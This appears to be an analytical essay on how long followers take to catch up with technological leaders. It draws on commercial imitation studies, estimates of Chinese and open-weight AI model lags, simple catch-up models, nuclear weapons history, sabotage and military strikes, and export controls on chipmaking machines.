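Companies copy each other's products far more often than states copy weapons, so economists have larger samples. In *Imitation Costs and Patents* (1981), Edwin Mansfield, Mark Schwartz and Samuel Wagner studied 48 new products in the chemical, drug, electronics and machinery industries. On average, copying a product cost about 65% as much as developing it and took about 70% as long. For about one in seven products, copying cost at least as much as developing the original. Competitors copied about 60% of the successful patented products within four years.

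Information spreads much faster than the ability to use it. Mansfield (1985) surveyed 100 American firms and found that rivals generally had detailed information about a new product within about a year.

The US Air Force began to define what became the F-22 in 1981 and had it in service 24 years later. At Mansfield's 70%, a follower would have taken about 17 years. China took roughly 20 years from the start of its programme to put the J-20 in service, which is not far off. Britain designed and built *Dreadnought* in about two years, and Germany needed three to five years to match it. Relative to the time the original took, Germany was slower than China.

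This calculation is rough. It overstates China's performance, because the J-20 wasn't as good as the F-22, and *Dreadnought* drew on decades of earlier British shipbuilding. But it suggests that lags in advanced weapons may have grown partly because the weapons take much longer to develop. Even without knowing whether copying itself has become harder, a forecaster can assume that if the leader needed 20 years, a follower starting from a similar industrial base will probably need more than ten.

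Commercial lags have shortened over time. Rajshree Agarwal and Michael Gort's *First-Mover Advantage and the Speed of Competitive Entry* (2001) covers 46 major new products introduced in the United States between 1887 and 1986. Around 1900, the first company to sell a product had the market to itself for almost 33 years on average. For products introduced between 1967 and 1986, the average was 3.4 years. Agarwal and Gort attribute much of the change to knowledge and skilled people moving more easily between firms, and to more firms being able to enter the market.

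This conflicts with Gilli and Gilli less than it seems to. A competitor enters a market when it sells any version of the product, even a poor one, whereas Gilli and Gilli ask when a follower matches the best version. Companies can also buy a rival's product and hire its engineers, which is rarely possible with a stealth fighter. For a dangerous technology, the commercial measure has the advantage of recording when a follower first has something that works.

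### How many months behind are followers in AI?

In artificial intelligence, analysts now measure lags in months. Many estimates compare closed models, which companies run on their own computers, with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Most leading open-weight models are Chinese, so the comparison also gives a rough idea of China's lag behind the United States.

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated in October 2025 that open-weight models matched the best closed ones after about three months on average. In December 2025 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, put the gap at four to eight months. Epoch estimated that Chinese models had lagged by an average of seven months since 2023.

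Estimates from late 2026 seem to conflict. On 5 October, Bloomberg Intelligence reported that the best Chinese models trailed their American rivals by only 3% on benchmark scores, down from about 9% in May and 15% earlier in the year. According to The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026), the figure comes from LiveBench, a set of questions and tasks on which a model from China's DeepSeek scored 81.1 and the best model from America's Anthropic scored 83.4. Only three of the top 15 models were Chinese, so the small gap describes China's best model better than its AI industry as a whole.

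By November, news coverage was about China falling further behind. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* cites a September estimate by Mozilla that open-weight models were three to six months behind, and warns that the lag could grow to nine months as Chinese companies find it harder to get advanced chips and to train on the output of American models. Epoch had already estimated that one leading Chinese model was six to seven months behind an American one, and a stronger American model had come out since. On another index, from the company Artificial Analysis, the best American model scored 65 and the best Chinese model scored 47, which is 28% lower.

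Some of the disagreement comes from how the models were measured. LiveBench and the Artificial Analysis index contain different tasks, and Artificial Analysis had recently changed its method in a way that slightly disadvantaged Chinese models. A month is also long enough for a new release to change who leads and by how much.

### Why the gap can shrink while the lag grows

Even with one test and perfect measurements, the score gap could shrink while the lag grew. In the earlier example, the score doubled every ten years, so a constant lag of 20 years produced an ever wider gap. If the test has a maximum score, the same lag produces a narrowing gap as both sides approach that maximum.

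Suppose the maximum score is 100, and the leader starts at zero and halves its distance from 100 every six months. After one year the leader scores 75, and a follower six months behind scores 50. After three years the leader scores 98.4, and a follower now twelve months behind scores 93.8. Although the lag has doubled, the gap in scores has fallen from 25 points to less than 5.

In general, if the halving time is *h* and the lag is *k*, the gap at time *t* is

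gap = 100 × 2^(−*t*/*h*) × (2^(*k*/*h*) − 1).

A longer lag makes the last factor bigger, but the factor before it keeps shrinking towards zero. Once the leader is close to 100, the gap is almost equal to the follower's distance from 100, so any improvement by the follower will shrink it.

The time lag is the gap in scores divided by the leader's rate of improvement when it passed through those scores. DeepSeek's model was 2.3 points behind on LiveBench. If the leader had been gaining one point a month, the lag would be a little over two months. At 0.3 points a month, it would be nearly eight. Bloomberg Intelligence's 3% figure could therefore mean a short lag or a long one.

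Scores can also bunch together because each further improvement takes more investment. Raman, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, model AI developers as competitors who divide their investment among different skills, and show that these diminishing returns can crowd competitors together at the top. In data from a public leaderboard, they found that the top became more crowded and that developers improved most in the categories where they were behind. Developers still kept their particular strengths, so two models with nearly equal overall scores may be far apart on the one task that worries a leader.

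To estimate when a threat will arrive, the lag on the relevant task is more useful than the gap in overall scores. But measured lags cover only models that outsiders can test. The leader's real lead could be longer or shorter than the published figure, depending on whether the leader or the follower has a better model it hasn't released.

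## Why do some followers copy quickly and others slowly?

A follower can advance by doing its own research or by learning from the leader. If Gerschenkron was right that followers further behind have more to borrow, a society can pick up old technology quickly and still take a very long time to match the leader's newest technology.

### A simple model of catch-up

Suppose that a follower's own research adds *a* units of capability a year, and that diffusion closes a share δ of the capability gap *G* each year. Then

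follower's progress per year = *a* + δ*G*.

With *G* = 10, *a* = 1 and δ = 0.2, the follower initially gains 3 units a year, 2 of them from diffusion. Once the gap falls to 5, diffusion adds only 1 unit a year.

Now suppose that the leader halts. The gap shrinks at the rate *a* + δ*G*, and after *t* years what is left of it is

(*G* + *a*/δ)·e^(−δ*t*) − *a*/δ.

Setting this to zero gives the time the follower needs to draw level:

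*T* = ln(1 + δ*G*/*a*) / δ.

Here are the results for a gap of 10 and δ = 0.2.

| Own research (*a*) | Years to close half the gap | Years to draw level | Years to draw level without diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 5.5 | 10 |
| 0.25 | 2.9 | 11 | 40 |
| 0 | 3.5 | never | never |

A follower's own research matters most near the end of catching up, when there is little left to copy. A follower that does a quarter as much research takes twice as long to catch up, but less than a year longer to get halfway. With no research of its own, it never catches up, but it still gets halfway in three and a half years. If a leader is worried about a follower building a weapon that the leader built decades ago, the follower's ability to copy may matter more than its ability to invent.

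Leaders don't usually halt. If the leader advances by *v* units a year, the gap changes by *v* − *a* − δ*G* a year, and it stops changing when

*G* = (*v* − *a*)/δ.

The gap settles at this size as long as *v* is greater than *a*. A leader that moves more slowly than *a* eventually loses its lead. With *v* = 3, *a* = 1 and δ = 0.2, the gap settles at 10, which puts the follower 3.3 years behind. If *a* is 0.25, it settles at 13.75, or 4.6 years behind. These lags are similar, but if the leader stopped, the first follower would need 5.5 years to draw level and the second 12.4. The lag alone therefore doesn't show how long a halted leader would stay ahead.

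### Where the model comes from

The idea that a follower improves in proportion to how far behind it is goes back to Nelson and Phelps (1966), in *Investment in Humans, Technological Diffusion, and Economic Growth*. They argued that educated people adopt new methods sooner, citing American farmers, among whom the better educated had tended to take up profitable innovations first. They admitted that some of these farmers may simply have come from prosperous, progressive families. In their model, an economy's technology improves each year by a share of the gap between it and the best available technology, and education raises that share. The best technology improves at a steady percentage rate, so the gap settles at a constant percentage of the economy's own level. If the best technology improves by 2% a year and the economy's technology improves by 4% of the gap each year, the best technology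 stays 50% ahead.

Nelson and Phelps left out the follower's own research. Benhabib and Spiegel (2002), in *Human Capital and Technology Diffusion*, added it and applied the model to countries. They also questioned whether a follower always learns more by being further behind, since very advanced technology may be no use to a country that lacks the things it depends on. In their alternative, the share of the gap that a follower absorbs each year is proportional to its own level relative to the leader's. Suppose the leader is at 100 and the highest possible share is 20% a year. In the original model, followers at 10, 50 and 90 gain 18, 10 and 2 units a year from diffusion. In the alternative, they gain 1.8, 5 and 1.8.

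Data on productivity in 84 countries from 1960 to 1995 fit the alternative better. Benhabib and Spiegel estimated that in 1960 a country's people needed about 1.8 years of schooling on average for its productivity to grow faster than America's. Of the 27 countries below that level, 22 fell further behind over the next 35 years. This is weaker evidence than a successful forecast would be, because the threshold came from the same data. But it does suggest that the simple model overestimates how fast very backward followers learn. For example, a farming society wouldn't absorb a fifth of nuclear physics in its first year of contact.

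*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) applies an equation of the same form to artificial intelligence, without citing Nelson and Phelps, and derives the formula for *T* given above. In a fuller version, the follower's research speeds up as it gets more computing power and better models. In the main example, a follower six months behind needs twelve months to catch a leader that halts, and diffusion accounts for 81% of the follower's initial progress.

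The six-month lag and the twelve-month catch-up time both come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan chose the rates of research and diffusion to fit them. The 81% therefore follows from these assumptions and is not a measurement of how much any country copies. It is also sensitive to them. In the simple model with constant research, the same lag and catch-up time imply a diffusion share of 80%. Changing only the lag to four months would raise the share to 94%, and changing it to eight would lower it to 58%.

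Gan's comparisons between followers are more useful than the exact numbers. A follower that is also six months behind, but has kept pace entirely through its own research, catches up in six months instead of twelve. To tell these two followers apart, a leader has to know what determines *a* and δ. The best evidence on that comes from nuclear weapons projects.

### Knowing that it can be done

Until 1945 nobody could be sure that an atomic bomb was practical, and the uncertainty held governments back. In the United States, Vannevar Bush, who ran wartime research, set up three scientific committees to study the question. According to Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, Bush asked President Roosevelt to back a large effort only after the third committee reported that a weapon might be possible in a reasonable time. Roosevelt gave his initial approval in October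 1941, at about the time Germany decided against a project on that scale.

A single fact can save other people years of thought. Only two physicists, Leo Szilard and Lev Landau, seem to have thought of the nuclear chain reaction between 1933 and the end of 1938. After the discovery of fission became public in January 1939, three more thought of it independently within about a week (Ord 2022, *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*).

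After Hiroshima, every government knew that a bomb would work. That knowledge probably did more to make governments start projects sooner than to help them finish faster. The Soviet Union knew from August 1945 and still needed four years to build a bomb, compared with three for the United States.

Followers can also find a route the leader missed. American, British and Soviet teams all gave up on the gas centrifuge during the war, but small Soviet and American teams got it working afterwards. Ord thinks the wartime teams could have made it work, and that the American and Soviet teams settled on a basic design too early. A leader that judges by how hard its own route was may therefore overestimate how long a follower will take.

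### What the plans leave out

MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argue in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* that tacit knowledge is crucial to making nuclear weapons, so a state that has the documents but not the skills must reinvent much of the work. They conclude that if weapons design stopped and the designers trained no successors, the world would have uninvented the bomb in an important though limited sense.

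The Soviet Union and Britain both began by trying to copy the bomb that the Americans tested in July 1945. Both drew on the knowledge of Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who worked on the American project as a member of the British team and passed documents to the Soviet Union. Britain had his direct help until his arrest in 1950. Yet the Soviet copy took slightly longer than the original, and the British one took six years by Hymans's dates. Both countries had to work out for themselves what the Americans had learned by doing, and The Independent notes that the British bomb differed significantly from the American one.

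The plans may have helped the Soviet Union a great deal, even though it took a year longer than the United States. It had just lost more than 20 million people and much of its industry, while the United States had the largest economy in the world and no fighting on its mainland. To measure how much the plans helped, one would need to compare the Soviet time with how long the Soviet Union would have taken without them, rather than with the American time.

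Britain took two years longer than the Soviet Union to copy the American bomb, even though it had scientists who had worked on the original. This is a problem for MacKenzie and Spinardi, because Britain should have been faster if a shortage of tacit knowledge had been the main obstacle. The comparison doesn't show that the scientists' skills were unimportant, since they had seen only parts of the American project and Britain spent less than the Soviet Union did. It does suggest that money and priority could outweigh those skills.

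Dennis gives another example from inside the United States. In 1952 the government opened a second weapons laboratory at Livermore, California. Its designers had access to everything the original laboratory at Los Alamos had written down, yet their first two tests failed. This was partly because they were deliberately trying designs quite unlike the existing ones, so the failures don't show that they would have been unable to copy an existing one.

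There is better evidence that design skill takes a long time to learn. According to Dennis, American laboratories needed about ten years to turn an excellent astrophysicist into a good weapons designer, and even at the height of the Cold War the country had only about 50 people at that level. A first bomb doesn't require that much expertise, since nobody had ten years' experience in 1945. But a follower that wants to match the leader's latest weapons may need it, which is one reason the last part of the gap is slow to close.

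Tacit knowledge also becomes less of a barrier as a technology ages. In the 1930s, laboratories that wanted a cyclotron, an early particle accelerator, often couldn't build one without hiring someone its inventor had trained at Berkeley. PCR, a method for copying DNA, once depended on a few technicians with unusual manual skill, but now a laboratory can buy a machine for it. When manufacturers build the skill into equipment, followers can import that equipment, and δ rises.

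### The Nth Country Experiment

From 1964 to 1967 an American weapons laboratory tested how far inexperienced people could get in designing a nuclear bomb from public sources alone. It hired physicists who had recently finished their doctorates and knew little about nuclear physics. After one left and another replaced him, two of them completed a design in about three years, according to the Nuclear Museum's *Nth Country Experiment* (2019).

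It is still not publicly known whether the bomb would have worked. The two designers thought it would, partly because of how officials reacted when they presented it. But two reviewers at the laboratory found that the laboratory's calculations disagreed with the designers', and saw no good grounds for confidence in the size of the explosion. Much of the report remains secret. The historian Alex Wellerstein points out that nothing in the released text suggests that anyone except the designers expected the bomb to work as planned.

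If their design would have worked, two beginners took about as long to design a bomb as the United States took to build one. The Soviet Union took longer, even with stolen plans. It seems odd that the plans didn't save more time.

Stolen designs probably saved some followers little time because design was only part of the job, and often not the slowest part. Suppose a state starts designing a weapon and building the factories for it at the same time. The design takes three years, the factories take five, and making and testing the weapon then takes one more, so the whole project takes six years. If spies cut the design work to one year, the project still takes six, because the factories still take five. If the factories took only two years, the same stolen design would shorten the project from four years to three.

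This fits the Soviet case. The Soviet Union was short of uranium, and better drawings couldn't have replaced it. According to Ord, Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the Soviet project, thought that uranium captured in Germany had brought forward the start of its first plutonium reactor by about a year.

The findings from the experiment and the national projects are therefore compatible. The experiment suggests that a basic design wasn't much of a barrier even in the 1960s, though nobody built the weapon to check. The national projects show that a state with a good design can still be years from a bomb. They are also weaker evidence that tacit knowledge matters than MacKenzie and Spinardi suggest, because a shortage of materials or factories would have caused delays too. The Soviet Union lacked both equipment and some of the practical skill needed to run those factories, and the dates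 alone don't show how much of the delay each caused.

### Spies, allies and teachers

According to the Nuclear Museum, the Soviet Union had several spies in and around the British project, including Fuchs and the diplomat Donald Maclean. They reported on both production and the weapon, and revealed that other countries were taking the idea seriously. In *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), the historian David Holloway judged that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without this information, which would mean that spying saved two or three years. His estimate is plausible because Soviet scientists tested a bomb of their own design in September 1951, though by then they had also learned from copying the American design.

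The United States was once the follower in this field, and the information it needed had no effect until someone competent read it. In 1941 British scientists, who were ahead in theory, sent the Americans their secret findings, known as the MAUD report. Lyman Briggs, who ran the American programme, filed the report away without showing it to his scientists. When nobody replied, the physicist Mark Oliphant flew over from Britain to find out why. He told the American physicist Ernest Lawrence about the results in person, and both men pressed Washington to act.

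A follower keeps what its own people have learned even after an ally stops helping. By 1942 the United States was clearly ahead of Britain in developing the atomic bomb. Britain contributed scientists to the joint project, but an American law of 1946 cut it off from further help. China also lost its foreign help when the Soviet Union withdrew its experts in 1960, but it tested a bomb four years later.

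Even very generous help may save a follower little time. Dennis cites reports that in 1982 China gave Pakistan blueprints for a bomb and enough material for two. He thinks this did little to speed Pakistan up, because its engineers still had to learn how to build a bomb. By Hymans's dates, Pakistan had a usable weapon about eight years later. But it may have been able to build one earlier, and its leaders had political reasons not to finish or reveal one, so the learning may not have taken all eight years.

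Training a country's own scientists abroad seems to work better than recruiting foreign ones. Carrigan (2007), in *Learning to build the bomb*, found that successful nuclear states almost always relied on their own scientists, many of whom had trained abroad. South Africa, for example, sent students to Europe and the United States, and five of its laboratory heads trained at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago. The Soviet project, which used German scientists after World War II, is a partial exception to this pattern. When the Soviet Union collapsed, Western governments feared that its unemployed weapons scientists would move to countries that wanted the bomb, but there was no mass exodus.

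Foreign training is a weak predictor of success, because states that failed also used it, including Iraq, one of Carrigan's examples, which never built a bomb. Many countries with no interest in weapons also send physics students abroad. A leader that sees a follower sending students abroad can infer that δ may rise over the next decade, but not what the follower will do with the knowledge.

### Industry

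Soviet physicists were good enough to understand how to build an atomic bomb, but they couldn't make much progress until the state gave them mines, factories and a large workforce. In 1943 the Soviet project had about 20 scientists and 30 support staff, and Japan's had grown to about 100 researchers. At its peak the American project employed about one in every thousand Americans.

A strong industrial base raises both *a* and δ. It lets a follower do more of its own work, and it makes the leader's methods easier to use because the follower already has similar tools and suppliers. Ordinary skills learned for other purposes also help. Dennis notes that many American physicists of the 1930s had grown up building amateur radios, so they could already solder, find faults and read circuit diagrams.

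More recent projects have sometimes been able to buy equipment that earlier ones had to make, but they still need people who can run it. Carrigan describes how Iranian engineers, who had the materials and plenty of information, lost a number of centrifuges to a small assembly mistake. They found the cause themselves, and the mistake probably delayed them by only weeks. A project that makes hundreds of such mistakes can lose years, especially if its staff are afraid to report them.

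### Managers and rulers

Hymans explains slow projects mainly by rulers' bad management. In an interview (Keck 2012, *Jacques E. C. Hymans*), he says it is striking that so many states still have so much trouble with a technology from the 1940s. He acknowledges that other countries work to stop them, but puts more weight on what happens inside the project.

He starts from the fact that a bomb project needs many specialists to cooperate for years on work the ruler can't judge. They do this well if they care about professional standards and feel free to report bad news. A ruler who demands quick results, promotes loyal people over competent ones or sets teams against each other undermines those standards. The scientists then put their effort into pleasing the ruler and protecting themselves, and problems stay hidden until they are expensive to fix. More money or more threats don't help much,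 because they don't restore the scientists' commitment.

Hymans expects this to happen mostly in states that run on personal loyalty to the ruler, which political scientists call neo-patrimonial. States governed by rules and professional officials can withstand some meddling by their leaders, as an ISSF roundtable on his book explains. In Iraq, an example of the first kind, Saddam Hussein's government jailed two of its leading nuclear scientists around 1980 and later released one to help run the weapons project. *Why Saddam and Gaddafi Failed to get the Bomb*, in War on the Rocks, likewise describes the Iraqi and Libyan regimes as often chaotic and inefficient on the inside, even if they looked efficient to outsiders.

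The dictatorships that succeeded quickly are awkward cases for Hymans. Stalin put Lavrentiy Beria, the feared former head of his secret police, in charge of the Soviet project, and Mao was known to interfere with experts, yet both countries had a bomb within ten years. Hymans credits China's success to Nie Rongzhen, an unusually good manager who had the freedom to run the project and drew on his scientists' patriotism and professionalism. Soviet physicists seem to have had similar protection. In 1949 the authorities called off a conference that was going to condemn parts of modern physics on ideological grounds, reportedly because the bomb depended on that physics.

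These answers are reasonable, but they make the theory harder to use in a forecast. An outsider can tell whether a state runs on personal loyalty much more easily than whether someone like Nie is shielding the scientists from the ruler. An analyst who looks for such a person only after a project has succeeded will probably find one. A review from the Carnegie Endowment (2013) concludes, more modestly, that projects do best when they have high priority, gifted managers and leaders who don't interfere. It contrasts China with Yugoslavia, where Tito's generals never delivered the bomb he had ordered.

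The American project is closer to a controlled comparison, because the management changed while the country and most of the scientists stayed the same. Ord describes the programme as stuck for three years in a badly run committee with little money. Dennis is slightly less critical, and dates the first real work to Bush's arrival in June 1940. In 1942 the army gave the job to General Leslie Groves, who had just overseen the construction of the Pentagon, and the country had a bomb within three years. But the government also spent more than a hundred times as much in those three years as in the previous three, and it was now at war. Groves could not have built the factories on the committee's budget, and we don't know how much of the larger budget Briggs, who chaired the committee, would have wasted.

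## Can a leader slow a follower down?

A leader can often slow a follower down, but rarely by more than a few years when the follower has been determined to get the weapon. The longest delays have occurred when states stopped wanting it.

### Secrecy after 1945

The United States tried to protect its atomic monopoly mainly by keeping secrets. Holloway estimates that spying saved the Soviet Union two or three years, so secrecy good enough to stop the spies could have made the monopoly last roughly six or seven years instead of four. The American government also gave some information away in August 1945, when it published the Smyth Report, a general account of the project. The Soviet Union soon printed a translation.

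Secrecy also delayed an ally. The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 cut Britain off from American help, and Britain did not finish its own bomb until 1952. Nobody knows how much sooner it would have finished with that help, and the delay did little for American safety. Britain had already tested a hydrogen bomb when the United States resumed sharing weapons information in 1958.

A leader that suddenly stops publishing research can reveal what it is trying to hide. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American and British physicists had stopped publishing on fission, guessed why, and wrote to Stalin to urge a bomb project. Secrets also get harder to keep as more people work with them. West Germany and the Netherlands classified their centrifuge research in 1960 at the request of the United States, but in 1975 A. Q. Khan, an engineer who had worked for a Dutch contractor, took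 centrifuge designs home to Pakistan.

### Controls on nuclear equipment

After India's 1974 nuclear test, the main nuclear exporters formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group and agreed to limit what they would sell. Dartmouth's Nicholas Miller says the technology for making bomb material has become steadily harder to acquire since the 1970s. States that want it often have to use black markets, which are slow and expensive.

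Kemp doubts that export controls can stop a centrifuge programme, because nearly any state could build a basic centrifuge without goods that exporters can control. If he is right, they would not have stopped most of the past programmes he studied. He also says that a secret centrifuge plant is extremely hard to detect, and suggests that governments may have to return to addressing the reasons states want weapons.

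A defender of controls can reply that they don't have to stop everyone. They may stop badly organised states, which have started most of the projects since 1970 and, unlike well-run states, often can't make what they can't buy. Libya seems to be an example, since it depended on Khan's smuggling network for centrifuge parts and never got a plant working. But it received many of the parts, so its disorganisation might have stopped it even if the trade had been legal.

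Controls may have mattered more in Libya's case for the warning they gave other states. They pushed Libya towards a network that American and British intelligence had penetrated, and in October 2003 the United States and Britain arranged for a ship carrying parts to be intercepted. Libya gave up its programme two months later, although talks had already begun in March.

### Sabotage

The best-known act of sabotage against a nuclear programme is Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz plant in 2009 and 2010. Most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel. The Institute for Science and International Security, a research group in Washington, estimated that the worm broke about 1,000 centrifuges, roughly a tenth of those installed.

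Losing a tenth of the machines for a year would reduce output by only about five weeks' worth. Yet Obama administration officials put the total delay at 18 months to two years, David Sanger reported in The New York Times in 2012. If they were right, most of the delay came from indirect effects, such as engineers holding back expansion while they looked for the fault. Sceptics pointed out that Iran's output soon recovered and kept growing.

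Sabotage can also target people. Israel has killed a number of Iran's leading nuclear scientists, and the former inspector David Albright thinks this has made it much less certain that Iran could build a bomb that works as intended. He said that "knowledge can't be bombed, but know-how certainly can be destroyed", which applies MacKenzie and Spinardi's point about tacit knowledge to a programme under attack. How long the killings delayed Iran depends on how many other people had the same skills, which outsiders can't easily find out.

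### Iraq after the strike on Osirak

In June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built research reactor near Baghdad. People who regard the strike as a success often say it kept Saddam Hussein from getting the bomb. Duck of Minerva, a political science blog, quotes a writer who claimed the strike had halted Saddam's nuclear ambitions forever.

That claim is wrong, because Iraq was running a large secret weapons programme by the late 1980s. Braut-Hegghammer used new Iraqi sources in *Revisiting Osirak* and concluded that the attack set off a covert weapons programme that hadn't existed before, while forcing Iraq onto a harder and slower technical route. The programme was grossly inefficient, but ten years after the attack Iraq was close to being able to build a weapon. The inspectors who arrived after the 1991 Gulf War were surprised by how extensive the programme was, according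 to *Attacking Iran All But Guarantees Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, an opinion article in The American Conservative.

Whether the strike delayed an Iraqi bomb depends on how soon Iraq could have built one with the reactor intact. The political scientist Dan Reiter judged that the reactor was badly suited to making bomb material, and that Iraq might have needed until well into the 1990s to make enough for one bomb. Hot Air's *The Osirak attack backfired and so will an attack on Iran* (2012), which reports his estimate, adds that French technicians worked at the site and international inspectors visited regularly. If Reiter is right, the strike may have gained Israel no time, but it gained a good deal if Iraq was within a few years of a bomb, as Israeli officials feared at the time.

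A defender of the strike can also question whether it caused the covert programme. Iraq had been at war with Iran since September 1980, and Saddam might have ordered a weapon anyway. Braut-Hegghammer's sources make her account more convincing than an argument based only on timing, but they can't show what he would have decided without the attack.

A strike can reduce the danger in the near term but increase it later. Suppose a state has a 40% chance of starting a bomb project now, and the project would take eight years and always succeed. A strike adds three years but raises the chance of a project to 80%. The chance of a bomb within ten years falls from 40% to zero, but the chance within fifteen years rises from 40% to 80%. Whether the strike was worthwhile depends on what the leader does with the extra three years.

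Israel's 2007 attack on a Syrian reactor is better evidence that strikes can work, since Syria is not known to have rebuilt it. But Syria fell into civil war four years later, so the strike may not be the only reason. There are few other cases to learn from because attacks on nuclear facilities are relatively rare, as Fuhrmann notes in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*. The Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* finds that the record doesn't support the claim that such attacks always work.

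### Iran after June 2025

In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's main nuclear sites, and in February 2026 they began a second war against it. In May 2026 the Reuters reporters Slattery, Landay and Banco described the American intelligence estimates. The November estimate below is from Israel National News' *The threat from Isfahan*, an interview with Ephraim Asculai, who spent more than forty years at Israel's Atomic Energy Commission.

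| When | Who | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Before June 2025 | US intelligence | 3–6 months to build a bomb |
| Soon after the strikes | Early US assessments | Delay of a few months |
| July 2025 | US Defense Department | Delay of one to two years |
| Summer 2025 | US intelligence | 9–12 months to build a bomb |
| May 2026 | US intelligence | Unchanged |
| November 2026 | Asculai | Possibly no more than another two or three years' delay |

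The strikes of 2025 therefore added about six months to the American estimate, and two months of war in 2026 added nothing. One reason the war added nothing is that the American attacks in 2026 concentrated on conventional forces and Iran's leadership. Another is that bombing didn't remove Iran's stock of highly enriched uranium. Iran had about 440 kg before the 2025 strikes, enough for ten bombs if enriched further.

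The American figures measure how long Iran would need after deciding to build a bomb, so they don't predict a date. If Iran had started straight after the strikes, it would have had a bomb by about June 2026 on the summer 2025 estimate. The estimate was still 9 to 12 months in May 2026, so the analysts evidently didn't think Iran had made much progress.

Evidence from late 2026 is mixed on whether Iran is rebuilding. In October Rafael Grossi, head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), told the UN Security Council that it had seen no repair work at any of the bombed facilities, according to NDTV's *Iran Has Not Reconstructed Bombed Nuclear Sites*. But *In Iran, the Danger Is the Strike, Not the Test*, from the newsletter Transition Protocol, cites satellite analysis by the Institute for Science and International Security that shows reconstruction since June at a former weapons-research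 site and earthworks at a compound Israel hit in March. Grossi may have been speaking only of the nuclear facilities the IAEA monitors.

Inspectors can't settle the question because Iran has let them into only one site, the Bushehr power plant, since June 2025. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reports that on 13 November the IAEA said it couldn't rule out that Iran had diverted nuclear material. JNS's *Iran says IAEA can’t resume inspections until US military threat removed* reports that the agency doesn't know exactly where a new enrichment plant at Isfahan is.

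Iran's wish for a weapon may also have grown. The Insider's *AP* reports that on 12 November the Assembly of Experts, the clerics who choose Iran's supreme leader, urged the leadership to consider leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty and to revise its defence doctrine. Western officials now think the risk of a secret Iranian project is higher than before the first strikes, according to The Yeshiva World's *Western Analysts*. No one has shown that Iran has decided to build a bomb, but Iraq's covert programme took years to come to light, so it is too early to rule out the same in Iran.

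### Why the delay is so hard to measure

Measuring a delay requires comparing the programme with how it would have gone without interference, which nobody can observe. The closest substitute is a forecast made beforehand, but if the forecast predicted success too early, interference gets credit for time the programme would have needed anyway.

Comparing projects that leaders sabotaged with those they left alone can mislead even about whether sabotage slows a project down. Suppose sabotage adds two years to any project, and leaders sabotage only the projects they expect to finish soonest. Those would have taken six years and now take eight, while the rest take twelve. The comparison would suggest that sabotage shortens projects by four years.

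Damage to one part of a project may not delay the whole if another part takes longer, just as a stolen design saves little time when the factories take longer. During the Second World War, saboteurs and bombers repeatedly hit a Norwegian plant that supplied Germany's nuclear project, but Germany was so far from a bomb that the attacks probably didn't affect whether it got one.

Interference can also hide the evidence needed to judge its effect. The IAEA calls this a "loss of continuity of knowledge", which Financial Express' *Where is Iran’s enriched uranium?* explains as a gap in monitoring so long that inspectors can no longer confirm where material is or what condition it is in. A strike may delay the follower by six months but leave the leader unable to tell when that delay has ended.

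### Advanced chips and the machines that make them

The United States has tried since 2018 to keep China from making the most advanced computer chips. Makers of these chips depend on extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which uses very short-wavelength light to print tiny circuits. Only the Dutch company ASML sells EUV machines, and it says it has never sold one to a customer in China. In 2022 the United States added broad controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, including some older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, to keep China at least a generation behind.

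Many analysts expected China to need about a decade to match the West. In April 2025, ASML's chief executive said it would need "many, many years" to develop EUV. By then, a secret laboratory in Shenzhen had finished a prototype, according to Reuters' *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival Western chip power* (2025). Former ASML engineers built it by reverse engineering the company's machines, partly with components from old equipment. The prototype produced EUV light but hadn't made a working chip. The government wanted it to do so by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

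ASML needed 18 years to get from its first prototype in 2001 to commercial chips in 2019. If China took 70% as long, the average that Mansfield and colleagues found for copying commercial products, it would get there in late 2037. By 2030, it would have taken less than a third of ASML's time. China has the advantage of knowing that the machine works and of employing people who built it, but the early date still looks optimistic for a commercial machine. (A few working test chips could come much sooner.)

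News from 2026 supports some caution about claims of Chinese progress in EUV lithography. The Chinese startup Langdao Silex displayed an EUV light source, promising to commercialise it in three to five years. Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* reports that the company never switched it on at the show, and that nobody has verified its claimed output of more than 15 watts. ASML's test equipment had sources of about 10 watts in 2007, probably by a stricter measure, and even the 125 to 150 watt sources in a later series of machines were too weak for mass production. Jo (2026), in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, found that experts doubted China could develop a viable EUV machine within the next decade. One of them suspected that the announcements were partly meant to persuade the United States that its restrictions were pointless.

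China has made more progress with older technology. According to Li (2026), in *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes*, it began producing its own immersion DUV machines in July 2026. ASML produced its first ones about twenty years earlier. Huawei is also trying to get more out of existing equipment. *Китай разрабатывает передовой EUV-литограф* (2026), a Russian news report, says Huawei expects its designs to reach a transistor density by 2031 that would normally require a far more advanced process. Nobody outside Huawei has confirmed this.

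The controls have probably slowed China. Three people with knowledge of the Shenzhen project told Reuters that the controls had slowed China's progress for years and limited Huawei's production of advanced chips. If China could have bought EUV machines in 2019 and will make its own chips with EUV in 2030, the controls will have delayed its access by about eleven years. But if China had been able to buy from ASML, it might have had much less reason to build its own machines. The same policy can therefore delay a follower's access to a technology and make the follower independent of the leader sooner.

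A leader also loses time by announcing controls early. Two Chinese memory makers have stockpiled enough DUV machines for three years of expansion, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026). A new ban on sales would hardly affect them until the stock ran out. A ban on servicing would work faster, since output from unserviced machines would start to deteriorate within 12 to 18 months.

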